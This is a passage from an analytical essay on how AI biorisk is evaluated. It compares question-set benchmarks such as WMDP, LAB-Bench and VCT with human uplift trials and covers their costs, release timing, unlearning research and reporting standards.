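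Neither null result is strong evidence that the models were harmless. OpenAI acknowledged that 100 participants were enough to detect only very large effects, and that conventional statistics guard mainly against false alarms, whereas in this field missing a danger may be worse. But the estimates are evidence against the alarm raised by the MIT classroom exercise, because the large advantage it seemed to show did not appear once researchers added a comparison group.

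OpenAI had considered an automatically scored question set but chose to test with people instead. It reasoned that a fixed set of questions may understate what a user could get from a model, because a person can rephrase a question, correct the model's mistakes and follow up on useful answers. OpenAI also reported that paying participants, building software and keeping the work secure made trials with people expensive, and that every repetition would expose more people to dangerous information.

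### WMDP and the case for a public test

When Li and colleagues released WMDP two months later, they cited both January studies. They objected that existing tests were private, done by hand and highly specific. Because the tests were private, researchers outside the large companies could not work on ways to reduce the danger. And because each test covered only a few routes to misuse, a model could do badly on all of them and still be dangerous in a way nobody had tested. In the release announcement, they said that governments, industry and researchers had until then lacked a high-quality dataset for measuring hazardous knowledge.

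Mouton and colleagues at RAND had made almost the opposite complaint. They warned that too much standardisation produces "brittle solutions" that work only against a limited list of threats. They also doubted that anyone could automate red-teaming, because real attackers improvise.

The two sides worried about different kinds of narrowness. WMDP's biology questions range from the history of bioweapons to laboratory methods for reconstructing viruses, far more topics than five tasks or four scenarios can cover. But a team with seven weeks can change its plan, notice that a model is wrong and look elsewhere, and a four-option question allows none of this. Each method covers what the other leaves out, which is a reason to use both.

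WMDP also had direct links to the early studies with people. Kevin Esvelt, the MIT biologist who conceived the classroom exercise, co-wrote WMDP, as did several people at SecureBio, the organisation with which he and Soice were affiliated. His team's 2023 proposal to filter training data had the same aim as unlearning, which is to keep hazardous knowledge out of models. So people who had seen what a study with participants involved helped to write the question set, partly for unlearning experiments, for which such studies are poorly suited.

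Li and colleagues acknowledged several limits of WMDP. Its four-option questions may miss dangers that emerge only when someone carries out a whole task. They test whether a model has a piece of knowledge, but not whether it would give that knowledge in a useful form to someone planning an attack. A model that has memorised a fact can also do as well on a question as one that understands it. The team thought this a particular problem in biology, because many of the questions came from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data. A fixed set of questions also cannot keep up with new threats. The team warned that relying on WMDP alone could create a false sense of safety after unlearning.

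They did defend testing knowledge against the objection that equipment and materials are the real obstacles to making a weapon. They argued that laboratory automation and outsourcing may lower those obstacles, and that some knowledge helps a person get around them. This is a fair reason to measure knowledge, but it does not help anyone judge how much added risk a given score represents, which a company needs to know when deciding on safeguards.

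In the early edition of the WMDP paper, GPT-4 answered 81.6% of the biology questions correctly. OpenAI had just found that access to GPT-4 gave people at most a mild, statistically inconclusive advantage over people who had only the internet. The two results are compatible, since a model may know a great deal that a person could also look up. But a reader who saw only the WMDP score would probably have been more worried than one who saw only OpenAI's result. The score also meant that GPT-4, the best model of the day, had little room to improve on WMDP's biology questions when they came out.

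Li and colleagues suggested that a WMDP score above some threshold could flag a model for fuller evaluation, such as red-teaming by biosecurity experts. They did not propose the benchmark as a replacement for work with people. A company that stopped testing once it had the score would be going against their advice.

### LAB-Bench and VCT

FutureHouse released LAB-Bench in July 2024 as a test of research assistance. The paper's subtitle, *Measuring Capabilities of Language Models for Biology Research*, does not mention weapons.

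Studies with people continued in the meantime. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States began studying that same July how GPT-4o could help people with standard laboratory tasks, such as keeping cells alive in culture. Anthropic's *Strategic Warning for AI Risk*, published in March 2025, reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet approached and sometimes exceeded the human baseline on LAB-Bench tasks. The company then turned to small controlled studies and biodefence experts to judge what that expertise meant for biosecurity.

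SecureBio's VCT followed in April 2025. Unlike LAB-Bench, it was designed with misuse in mind, and it aimed to test tacit knowledge. Four of its nine authors, including Nathaniel Li and Dan Hendrycks, had also worked on WMDP. Li and colleagues had suggested that later benchmarks use questions whose answers are hard to search for. VCT's questions fit that description, since even expert virologists with internet access did poorly on them. VCT corrected some of WMDP's known weaknesses but kept the format of written questions with an answer key.

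### What arriving first can explain

Text-based studies with people came before all three published question sets, so the sets did not become the default simply by being first. OpenAI had also publicly explained the advantages of human participants before WMDP appeared, so ignorance of the alternative cannot explain it either.

In Arthur's model, though, an early lead matters only if each use of a method makes it more attractive to the next user. The first human studies gave later researchers little to build on. RAND tested teams for seven weeks and OpenAI tested individuals for an afternoon, with different tasks, scales and models. When the results diverged, OpenAI could list half a dozen possible reasons but could not tell which were right. Results from two such trials cannot be compared as directly as two models' scores on the same questions.

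It is therefore more plausible to claim only that the published sets were the first tests outsiders could rerun. The table shows how much of each test an outside researcher could repeat.

| Date | Test | What an outsider could repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Virology questions in MMLU | The whole test |
| June 2023 | Classroom exercise by Soice and colleagues | The general idea, without the original prompts |
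| 2023 | Red-teaming by Anthropic | Very little, since the experts used a secure interface |
| January 2024 | Team study by Mouton and colleagues | The design and scoring scale, with new teams and other models |
| January 2024 | Trial by OpenAI | The design, with new tasks and grading rules |
| March 2024 | WMDP | The whole test |
| July 2024 | LAB-Bench | The questions that FutureHouse put online |
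| April 2025 | VCT | Nothing without access to the questions |

The first row is a problem for the claim as it stands, because MMLU, the broad academic test from 2020, already contained virology questions that anyone could download. By 2021 a free program, the Language Model Evaluation Harness, could put such questions to a model in a standard form, and Li and colleagues later used it to run WMDP. The MMLU questions cover introductory material, and nobody wrote them to track weapons risk. But the unlearning that lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP score also cut its MMLU virology score from 52.4% to 22.9%, about what guessing would give, so the questions were still related to what WMDP measures. A researcher in 2023 could therefore have used them as a crude, repeatable measure of a model's virology knowledge.

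With that qualification, the claim holds for WMDP, which seems to have been the first test both written for weapons risk and open to anyone. It does not hold for LAB-Bench, an open test written for another purpose, or for VCT, which was written for weapons risk but whose questions were withheld.

VCT's success also counts against the idea that WMDP's head start locked developers in. VCT came out 13 months after WMDP, which by then had published scores and free software behind it, but large developers still adopted VCT. However, VCT is another question set, so its success doesn't show whether developers would have adopted a different kind of test as easily.

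## Cost and release schedules

The simplest explanation for why developers prefer question sets is that trials with people cost more and take longer. If that is right, lock-in isn't needed to explain why question sets became common. But published estimates differ on how much cheaper benchmarks are, and by one estimate a well-known benchmark cost more than the largest laboratory trial.

### What each kind of test costs to build

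In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a wet-lab trial in which 153 novices attempted tasks involved in making a virus, half with AI models and half with only the internet. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the study, put the cost of the trial at $1.9 million in a February 2026 post for METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. For comparison, he put the benchmarks VCT at an estimated $0.4 million and LAB-Bench at $2.9 million. He concluded that cost is less of a barrier to trials than people might assume.

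SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* puts the cost of developing a benchmark at tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars and the cost of a trial with enough participants at millions. It calls this jump a "cost cliff". The two accounts agree about VCT and roughly agree about trials, but they conflict over LAB-Bench, whose $2.9 million figure is about three times the top of SecureBio's range.

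The LAB-Bench figure probably covers more than LAB-Bench. It matches a $2,946,250 grant to FutureHouse, which Good Ventures' *FutureHouse — Benchmarks for Biology Research and Development* dates to March 2024. Open Philanthropy, which recommended the grant, described it as two years of support for "benchmarks", in the plural. LAB-Bench came out four months after the award, and FutureHouse said at the time that it expected to use the same process to build harder sets. If FutureHouse spent the grant evenly over two years, it would have spent about $0.5 million by the time LAB-Bench appeared, which is within SecureBio's range. This estimate is crude because FutureHouse may have started work before the award or used other money.

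Still, SecureBio's range looks too low for the most ambitious benchmarks. Through the same call for proposals, Open Philanthropy recommended $1.7 million over two years, nearly the cost of the Active Site trial, for a single benchmark. That benchmark is outside biology and tests how well models can evaluate, replicate and conduct scientific research.

The other two figures are also uncertain. Righetti labels the VCT figure an estimate and does not explain it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* confirms that the Forum supported VCT through the AI Safety Fund, which leading developers and philanthropies set up in 2023, but gives no amount. The $1.9 million figure for the trial has no breakdown and may be too low. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the trial, thanks companies for contributions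 to recruitment, laboratory space, equipment and training. If any of that was free or discounted, a group without such partners would pay more.

Both accounts come from interested parties. Righetti's post promotes Active Site's job openings, and SecureBio builds benchmarks. Even so, the figures suggest that VCT cost perhaps a fifth as much to build as the trial cost to run, and that an expensive benchmark costs nearly as much as the trial.

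### What it costs to test the next model

A developer that tests a new model on WMDP or VCT pays only to run the benchmark, because someone else has already paid to build it. SecureBio says running a benchmark costs a fraction of the development price, though the cost may still be significant for models that do a lot of computing before they answer. Adding to an existing benchmark is also cheap. In March 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended $37,000 to measure how groups of experts, working together, score on VCT. Good Ventures' *SecureBio — AI Biological Capabilities Dashboard* lists an $18,550 grant that month, about 1% of the cost of the Active Site trial, for a website tracking many models' biology scores.

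A trial is much harder to reuse. After eight weeks in a laboratory, the participants are no longer novices, so testing another model later requires new people and more laboratory time.

The difference grows with the number of models. For a benchmark, the cost per model is

B/n + m

where B is the cost of building it, n is the number of models it tests before someone has to replace it, and m is the cost of running it once. If VCT cost $0.4 million and developers use it on 20 models, the building cost comes to $20,000 per model, plus running costs. A new $1.9 million trial for each of the 20 would cost $38 million.

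This comparison is unfair to trials in one respect, because a single trial can include several models. Righetti says that most of a trial's costs are fixed and that adding a model is straightforward once the participants are there. At Active Site, however, participants in the AI group could switch freely between models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. This design is cheap, but it measures the effect of having all the models together and gives no separate result for any of them. A separate result for each model requires a separate group of people, although all the groups can share one control group. The cost per model is then

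(F + g(k + 1))/k

where F is the fixed cost, g is the cost of each group and k is the number of models. Suppose that 60% of Active Site's $1.9 million was fixed. F is then $1.14 million and g is $0.38 million. A trial of four models would need five groups and cost $3.04 million, or $760,000 per model.

The comparison also understates the cost of benchmarks if they soon stop being useful. The table gives the cost of testing 20 models under several assumptions and excludes the running costs of benchmarks.

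| Method | Total for 20 models | Cost per model |
|---|---|---|
| One benchmark at VCT's estimated price | $0.4 million | $20,000 |
| A new benchmark at that price for every four models | $2 million | $100,000 |
| One benchmark at the price given for LAB-Bench | $2.9 million | $145,000 |
| A new benchmark at that price for every four models | $14.5 million | $725,000 |
| A new trial for each model | $38 million | $1.9 million |
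| A trial for every four models, with a group for each | $15.2 million | $760,000 |
| A trial for every four models, all used by one group | $9.5 million | $475,000 |

Trials cost less than benchmarks only if the benchmark costs as much as the entire FutureHouse grant, is usable for just four models, and is compared with a trial that cannot detect differences between the models. At VCT's price, benchmarks are several times cheaper even if they have to be replaced often.

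How long a benchmark stays useful depends on what a developer wants from it. Righetti argues that models beat most benchmarks within months, which brings the yearly cost of benchmarks closer to that of trials. SecureBio says that benchmarks typically last a few generations of models. Both can be right, as VCT shows. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on it in early 2025, so even when VCT was new, it could offer little reassurance about the best models. But even the 2026 models are far from a perfect score, so developers can still use VCT to compare one model with the next. The $0.4 million spent on VCT therefore bought little rule-out evidence but a lot of information about progress.

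The cost of a trial also depends on the size of the effect it is meant to detect. Hong and colleagues planned for about 75 people per group, which would have given a 90% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 18.8% to 40.4%. But only 6.6% of the control group finished, far fewer than expected, which left the trial with about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Repeating their calculation with the lower rate shows that a trial would need about 440 people per group. This would cost roughly $5.6 million, using the split between fixed and other costs assumed above. SecureBio's "millions" may therefore be closer than $1.9 million to the cost of a conclusive trial.

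Smaller trials are affordable but seldom give conclusive results. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) recruited Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never done wet-lab work and asked them to make harmless bacteria produce a small protein. The pilot was too small for statistically significant results, but the team observed how participants worked with the model, the equipment and each other, and drew lessons for designing larger trials.

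### Release schedules

According to Righetti, developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release. The laboratory part of the Active Site trial alone ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Four new frontier models came out in that time. Hong and colleagues gave participants GPT-5 when OpenAI released it on 7 August, and Claude Opus 4.1 from 18 August. They published the paper in February 2026, six months after the last session.

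Some of that time was avoidable. Righetti thinks later trials could be faster without losing rigour, because his team has now learned how to run one. But an experienced team would save time mainly on preparation and analysis. Participants would still need weeks to learn techniques, fail and try again, and they would still have to wait for cells to grow. Security review can also delay publication. The Frontier Model Forum said beforehand that the release date would depend on a review of the results by an independent board of biosafety and national security experts.

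The short gap before release is a commercial decision, and a developer could hold a model back for eight weeks to run a wet-lab trial. But for a company competing to release the best model, the delay might cost far more than the trial's $1.9 million budget, and neither a grant nor a cheaper laboratory would remove that cost.

Text-based trials fit the schedule better, since those run by OpenAI and Anthropic took participants two days at most. Amazon has shown that even a large trial can come before release. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes its study with the consultancy Nemesys Insights, in which non-experts wrote attack plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some used a pre-release model from the start, some had only public tools, and others planned without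 the model on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second. The results informed Amazon's decisions about safeguards and deployment.

The release schedule is a good reason not to run wet-lab trials before launch, but a weak reason not to run text-based ones. A company that recruits participants and graders in advance can fit two days of planning into a gap of a few weeks, although the grading takes longer.

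### Staff, participants and experts

Righetti attributes the shortage of trials to a scarcity of people who can run them, especially people who are good at operations. Active Site's trial took a team of four more than a year of dedicated work. The team had to design and pilot the tasks, obtain ethics approval and recruit participants before the trial's eight weeks could begin.

Funding records partly support him. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, expects to direct more than $100 million to biosecurity in a year, according to its *Request for Proposals* for work in the field. A $1.9 million trial would be less than 2% of that. Active Site also found backers, including the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit.

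But the funding available in the field may not suit every kind of study. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), a call for biosecurity proposals, invited uplift studies as well as benchmarks, but it limited projects to one year and $600,000. VCT's estimated cost would have fitted under that cap, while Active Site's trial would have cost more than three times the cap and taken too long. In 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, eleven projects shared just over $5 million. One trial on the scale of Active Site's would have used roughly a third of that. SecureBio and FutureHouse received money for evaluations. Two of the other projects were to study people working with AI, but their titles suggest that neither was in biology.

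Limits on staffing and funding are also hard to separate. Experienced trial staff are scarce partly because few funders had paid for such trials, and a reliable budget for several years would let a team train more people. Righetti, whose post encourages readers to apply to Active Site, has a reason to stress hiring. Staffing probably limited how quickly large wet-lab trials could start once funders wanted them. For a university group or a small developer, $1.9 million is a serious obstacle in itself.

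Recruiting participants is another constraint. Active Site needed adults with almost no laboratory experience who could attend a four-hour session every weekday for eight weeks. It paid them by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol. Of the participants, 81% were undergraduates. Amazon's trial asked for much less time, but of the more than 7,000 people invited, more than 2,000 registered, and the trial ended up with 527 usable red teams. Its biology scenarios were open only to people who had taken at least one relevant college course but had not completed a biology degree.

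Ethics review adds preparation time but has not prevented trials. An outside ethics board approved Active Site's protocol and every amendment. The tasks used a non-pathogenic virus, and Hong and colleagues designed them so that the materials, taken together, were not dangerous. A trial closer to real weapons work would be harder to approve, and so would a trial of whether AI helps teams of experts create something new. Righetti expects the latter to be harder to staff and score as well.

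The need for experts depends on how a trial is graded. In the Active Site trial, instruments counted cells, sequenced DNA and measured virus, so most of the grading did not need a specialist's opinion. Text-based trials need expert graders every time. Gupta and colleagues used separate panels for the science and the operational side of each plan, and neither panel knew which participants had used the model. Benchmarks need experts mostly to write and check the questions. After that, a program can grade each new model without their help.

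The pool of specialists is small. Hong and colleagues thank more than 50 people for help with design, oversight, operations or comments on the paper. Four of VCT's nine authors are among them, including lead author Jasper Götting, who served on the trial's adjudication committee. We would expect this overlap if benchmarks and trials compete for the same people, but it also means that people who built a benchmark later helped with a trial.

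### How much cost and timing explain

Cost and timing are enough to explain why developers run benchmarks on nearly every model but wet-lab trials on almost none before release. Another benchmark score is cheap and available before the release date, while another wet-lab trial costs at least $1.9 million and produces results months too late. Even a developer that didn't care what others used (r = 0 in Arthur's model) would therefore make the same choice.

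Cost also helps explain why developers use shared sets as well as private ones. Building an equivalent of VCT might take $0.4 million and months of specialists' time, while running the existing test takes a small fraction of that. Developers would save this money and time even if no one compared scores.

Cost and release schedules are less convincing reasons for a large developer to skip text-based trials and rely on question sets alone, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon have all run such trials. They also do not fully explain why the first large wet-lab trial came only in 2025. Righetti thinks it should have happened earlier. Staffing probably contributed to the delay, as did low demand, because companies could cite low benchmark scores as evidence of safety until models began to outperform experts.

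Cost does not help explain why developers chose WMDP, LAB-Bench and VCT over other question sets that would have been just as cheap to run.

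## How reuse makes a published test harder to replace

When several question sets cost about the same to run, a developer has reason to choose one that others already use, because readers will know how to interpret the score and the software to run it probably exists. These advantages correspond to r in Arthur's model, the value that each earlier adopter adds for the next. They make a test hard to replace only if a new test could not easily match them.

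### Shared scores

Readers need other models' scores to tell whether a score of 60% puts a new model ahead or behind. As more developers use the test, the number of possible pairwise comparisons grows quickly, from 10 with five models to 190 with 20. But readers mostly want to compare a new model with its predecessor and its current rivals, so the gain from each additional user shrinks. In Arthur's model of technology adoption, this leaves room for a second technology.

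Published tests also let outsiders add comparisons that a developer left out. In its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind compared the model's scores only with those of other Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how it compared with human experts. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, an October 2025 comparison of three developers' reports, added experts' scores from earlier publications. Gemini outperformed the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of VCT, the virology test, so that comparison favours the model.

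Few uplift trials allow comparisons across developers. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed a trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic, which had tested its own model. The list evidently left out older work, since OpenAI had run a trial with GPT-4 eighteen months earlier. To get a comparable result, a rival would need Anthropic's tasks and grading rubric, as well as similar participants. To include Claude in the same trial, it would also need a version without safeguards, which Anthropic would have little reason to provide.

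A new question set can catch up with an old one much more easily, as VCT's history shows. For its report on o3, OpenAI used an early version of the test in which the model picks a single answer. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, which suggested the newer model was no better at virology. SecureBio later ran both models in its stricter select-all format, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. OpenAI's format had probably become too easy to show the difference between them.

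Two scores on "VCT" may come from different tests, which makes the shared name less useful. But SecureBio could get past scores for its own format by running it on an older model. Anyone with a new question set can do the same for every model that is still available, whereas running a trial for each of those models would be impractical. Shared scores therefore give question sets a large advantage over trials, but give WMDP or VCT only a small advantage over a new question set.

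Developers have also been willing to give up comparability with published scores. OpenAI rewrote LAB-Bench's multiple-choice ProtocolQA questions as open-ended ones for the o3 report, so its scores could no longer be compared with those others had published. Anthropic's 2026 change to VCT carried a similar risk, although Anthropic said the results remained comparable.

### Ready-made software

Inspect Evals, a collection of AI tests in the UK government's Inspect software, divides WMDP into separate tasks for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A user starts each task with a single command that names the model, and can add a short option that limits the run to ten questions to check that everything works. The maintainers were still updating the WMDP package in February 2026.

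Reusing existing code to run a published test saves a student or a small company time and removes some opportunities for error. It saves a large developer very little, because a program that presents four-option questions and counts the right answers is easy to write.

People who use the same software also follow the same testing procedure. Inspect prompts the model to write its answer in a fixed form and checks the letter. The procedure in the *Beam Model Technical Report* instead takes the letter the model assigns the highest likelihood. A model that assigns the correct letter the highest likelihood but ignores the required form could lose the point under Inspect and earn it under the other procedure. Scores are easier to compare if everyone uses the same package, so in this respect each additional user makes the package more useful to later ones.

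Someone who knows how to run WMDP in Inspect can run another test in the collection by changing the name in the command, without the retraining a QWERTY typist needs for a new keyboard. The software makes all the tests in the collection easier to use, so it doesn't tie anyone to WMDP in particular.

### Research on removing knowledge

WMDP is most firmly established in research on unlearning, which Li and colleagues designed it partly to support. In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, for example, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) insert small removable modules into a model's middle layers. The modules push the model's internal activity on hazardous text away from the pattern that supports its original answers. A mathematical constraint limits the changes to directions that have little effect on ordinary text.

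Like Li and colleagues, they want to lower accuracy on WMDP to about 25% without lowering it on MMLU. The table gives some of their results for the open model Zephyr-7B. Gradient ascent, an earlier method, trains the model to do worse on the hazardous text. NPO and RMU are also earlier methods, and UUE-L is one of the two new ones.

| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5% | 60.8% |
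| Gradient ascent | 24.7% | 24.3% |
| NPO | 48.2% | 44.0% |
| RMU | 40.9% | 42.4% |
| UUE-L | 35.8% | 49.3% |

Gradient ascent lowers the model's WMDP score to the target of 25%, the score expected from guessing, but it also destroys the model's general ability, leaving it no better than guessing on MMLU. UUE-L does better than NPO and RMU on both tests, although it leaves the model well above 25% on WMDP and lowers its MMLU score by more than 11 points.

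Readers can also check these figures against earlier results. Li and colleagues' first method, CUT, brought the same model down to 29.3% on biology, lower than RMU or UUE-L in the table. The model's MMLU score hardly fell, but that result is harder to compare because Wang and colleagues focused on MMLU topics close to biosecurity and cybersecurity, where damage is more likely. The difference in biology scores might come from different settings or from a real difference between the methods. Readers could not have noticed it if Wang and colleagues had used a new question set.

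Changing the test would therefore take substantial work, and more than the questions would have to change. WMDP comes with collections of papers and documents that researchers use as the material to be forgotten, and a replacement would need its own. This is close to what David called technical interrelatedness. The choice of material also affects which methods researchers can test. Wang and colleagues left out several methods they had tried on another benchmark, because those methods need hazardous material in the form of dialogue and WMDP provides plain text.

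But switching to another test takes less work than it first appears. Wang and colleagues reran the older methods themselves instead of copying published scores, so they could have run them on a different test as well. They already used a second benchmark, TOFU, which has models forget invented authors.

WMDP still suits unlearning research, which mostly uses small open models and aims to lower the score. A benchmark can be too easy for judging the most advanced models and still be a good test of whether unlearning has removed knowledge from a small one. Counting papers that use WMDP would therefore exaggerate how much risk testing depends on it, because many of those papers don't assess how dangerous a new model is.

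### Reporting standards

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, August 2025) proposes a standard of 28 criteria, in six groups, for how developers report chemical and biological benchmarks.

| Group | Criteria | Example of what a report should include |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | A sample question and answer |
| Test construction and scoring | 9 | Who wrote the answer key |
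| Model elicitation | 3 | Which safeguards were active during the test |
| Model performance | 3 | The uncertainty of the score |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts did, or why there is no such comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | What result would have changed the developer's conclusion |

Under STREAM, a report earns one point for fully satisfying a criterion and half a point for partly satisfying it. The information must be in the report itself, even if the benchmark's paper contains it. The score covers only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for thoroughly describing a poor test.

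McCaslin and colleagues said they started with benchmarks because benchmarks are common in model reports, their methods differ from those of red-teaming and uplift trials, and the team had limited capacity for a first version. They warned that meeting the standard would not be enough for the other methods. They also interviewed people who had run uplift studies and added an appendix of preliminary advice, which recommends borrowing from the reporting rules for clinical trials.

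They also did not treat benchmarks as the best evidence. In their sample text for an imaginary model, an uplift study is the primary evidence, red-teaming is important, and WMDP is supporting evidence. They describe WMDP as valuable for comparing models but limited by its academic, multiple-choice questions.

The standard slightly favours published tests. Six of its nine criteria on test construction apply only to tests that are not multiple choice. To meet the minimum requirement for the answer key, a developer using an unmodified public benchmark need only name the benchmark and its designers' institution, but for any other test it must describe the qualifications of the people who wrote the key. A developer whose model is not among the most advanced can also compensate for a missing human baseline by comparing its score with a stronger model's, which is possible only if both models took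 the same test.

McCaslin and colleagues warned that if each new model only has to look acceptable beside the last, the accepted level of risk can rise until every model is dangerous. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* relies on this kind of comparison, between CWM and similar open models.

The savings in paperwork are too small to explain a developer's choice of method. McCaslin and colleagues tried to keep the added work small, and found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria. Two of the eight authors worked at SecureBio and another, Luca Righetti, co-authored the Active Site trial, so their affiliations do not point to a one-sided interest.

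The October 2025 comparison applied the STREAM standard to reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published before the standard existed. At least one report partly or fully met 16 of the 23 criteria, and none met the other seven. Using a published test did not guarantee good reporting. OpenAI's entry for its rewritten ProtocolQA at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, compared with 8 of 22 for a private set of long-form questions, but Google's entries for VCT and WMDP did no better than 5 of 19. None of the reports included a sample question, although Google could have copied one from WMDP.

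Three reports are a small sample, and all three analysts had helped write STREAM, though they invited each company to challenge the grades. The results still suggest that in spring 2025 developers were not choosing published tests for the sake of thorough documentation.

Guidance for trials with people came later, from a separate project. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines for planning and judging these trials. They address problems that benchmarks do not have, such as members of the control group secretly using AI, or a company updating its model halfway through the study. For new causal claims, the guidelines set a significance threshold of 0.005, a tenth of the usual 0.05. By the standard formula, a trial would then need about 70% more participants to keep an 80% chance of detecting the same effect. Following this advice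 would make trials more convincing but more expensive, whereas following STREAM adds little to the cost of a benchmark.

Public bodies have begun with benchmarks too. In January 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, announced draft guidelines in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It acknowledged that benchmarks cannot meet every objective, but considered them particularly useful for organisations short of time, expertise or resources. It expected to produce guidelines for other methods later. In July NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excluded red-teaming and human uplift studies from its own best-practice document.

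Official guidance available in 2026 gave developers more help with running a benchmark than with running a trial. The simplest explanation is that benchmarks are easier to standardise. This guidance could help to keep benchmarks in use, but it cannot explain how they became common, because all of it appeared after WMDP, LAB-Bench and VCT.

### Harder question sets

Ho and Berg observe that published benchmarks saturate rapidly. Harder ones have soon followed. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that models' scores on WMDP's biology questions level off well below 100%, which suggests that some answers in the key are wrong. Models may therefore have had even less room to improve on WMDP than their scores suggested.

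VCT was harder, but it also became outdated quickly. Cai (2025) said in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk on SecureBio's work, that GPT-4o matched the median expert virologist on VCT. OpenAI had released GPT-4o in 2024, the year before VCT was published.

*2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes VCT as the leading reference point for discussions of AI and biological risk, which is SecureBio's view of its own product. It also lists three newer SecureBio sets: the World Class Bio benchmark, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. Each covers a different part of biology, so they extend VCT as much as they replace it.

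VCT succeeded even though WMDP had a head start, which is evidence against lock-in of any one question set. SecureBio's quick additions to VCT are further evidence. WMDP still appears in 2026 reports, such as those on CWM and Beam, but this is weak evidence of lock-in because a developer can easily run an old test alongside a new one.

The newer sets are also less open. VCT has a public paper, but Mueller and Donoughe describe the three later sets as non-public. Outsiders therefore cannot build on the newer sets as unlearning researchers built on WMDP, and that kind of reuse cannot make them harder to replace.

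Developers may become attached to a supplier rather than to a particular test. SecureBio licenses its evaluations to several leading developers, and Mueller and Donoughe say this gives its tools a lasting way to inform real decisions. A company that already has contracts and security arrangements with SecureBio can probably add its next test easily. That would favour SecureBio's products, but not necessarily question sets, because its scientists also question models at length before release.

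### Tests for agents

Two of SecureBio's newer tests move away from written questions. The Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark (ABC-Bench) tests agents, which are models that can use software tools and work through a task in several steps. Cai describes tasks in which the agent writes a computer script or a laboratory protocol. Agents that did not refuse could match the median human expert, and SecureBio tested some of the protocols in a laboratory.

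The other test, ABLE, measures how well agents use specialised biological AI tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Mueller and Donoughe report that agents used protein-design tools effectively but applied their knowledge inconsistently across a multi-step design process. Separate questions could easily miss that weakness, because a model can answer each one correctly and still fail to connect the steps.

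These tests go beyond question answering. On VCT, the model chooses among prewritten explanations, while on ABC-Bench it has to produce something that works. A harmless equivalent would be having an agent write a bread machine's program and then checking the loaf.

Agent tests are still benchmarks. The tasks are fixed, and a developer can give them to its next model without recruiting anyone. Much of what has been built around question sets also applies to agent tests. STREAM's criteria already cover them, including whether developers report the number of subtasks and how they defined success. Inspect includes a standard framework for running agents, and McCaslin and colleagues accept the framework's name as a sufficient description of the set-up.

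Scores on agent tests are harder to compare than scores on written questions, because an agent's performance depends on its tools, the software that guides it and its computing environment. Two developers could get different results from the same model. Nevertheless, according to Mueller and Donoughe, several of these agent tests and related efforts were used in multiple real assessments during 2025. Evaluators would have had little reason to use them if comparable scores mattered most. Their use suggests that neither developers nor their contractors are locked in to written questions, even if most of their tests still use them.

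Switching from questions to agent tasks is much easier than switching to trials, because neither questions nor agent tasks need participants. ABC-Bench measures what a model can do by itself, and a laboratory check can establish that its protocol works when trained people follow it. Only a study with beginners can show whether a beginner could follow the same protocol.

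## What happened when scores were checked against people in a laboratory

By the end of 2025, two research groups had tested whether beginners do better in a laboratory with an AI model than with the internet alone. Neither found a statistically significant benefit on its main task, although models at the time outscored most experts on VCT, the virology test. A model can score highly without helping beginners in the laboratory for several reasons. It may pick the right option without knowing the biology. A beginner may not know what to ask, whether to believe the reply or how to carry out the instructions by hand. The internet may also already offer the same help.

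### Choosing answers without seeing the questions

In 2023 Soice and colleagues proposed removing the most dangerous publications from models' training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried something similar in *Deep Ignorance*, training small language models on text with hazardous biology filtered out. They planned to measure the effect with WMDP's biology questions, but first they checked how far a score reflects knowledge. They gave three open models the four answer options for each question without the question itself.

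The models scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%, compared with 25% for guessing, and all three answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly. If their successes had been unrelated, all three would have been right on only about 180, so they were probably responding to the same features of the options. One such feature is length, since always picking the longest option gets 46% right. The highest scorer, Llama 3.3, probably didn't rely on memory of the published test, because its reported training data ended about three months before WMDP came out.

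Some of these successes reflect knowledge. If four options are statements about mitochondria and only one is true, a model that knows cell biology can pick it out without seeing the question. The scores of 50% to 55% therefore mix knowledge with test-taking shortcuts, and this experiment cannot separate the two.

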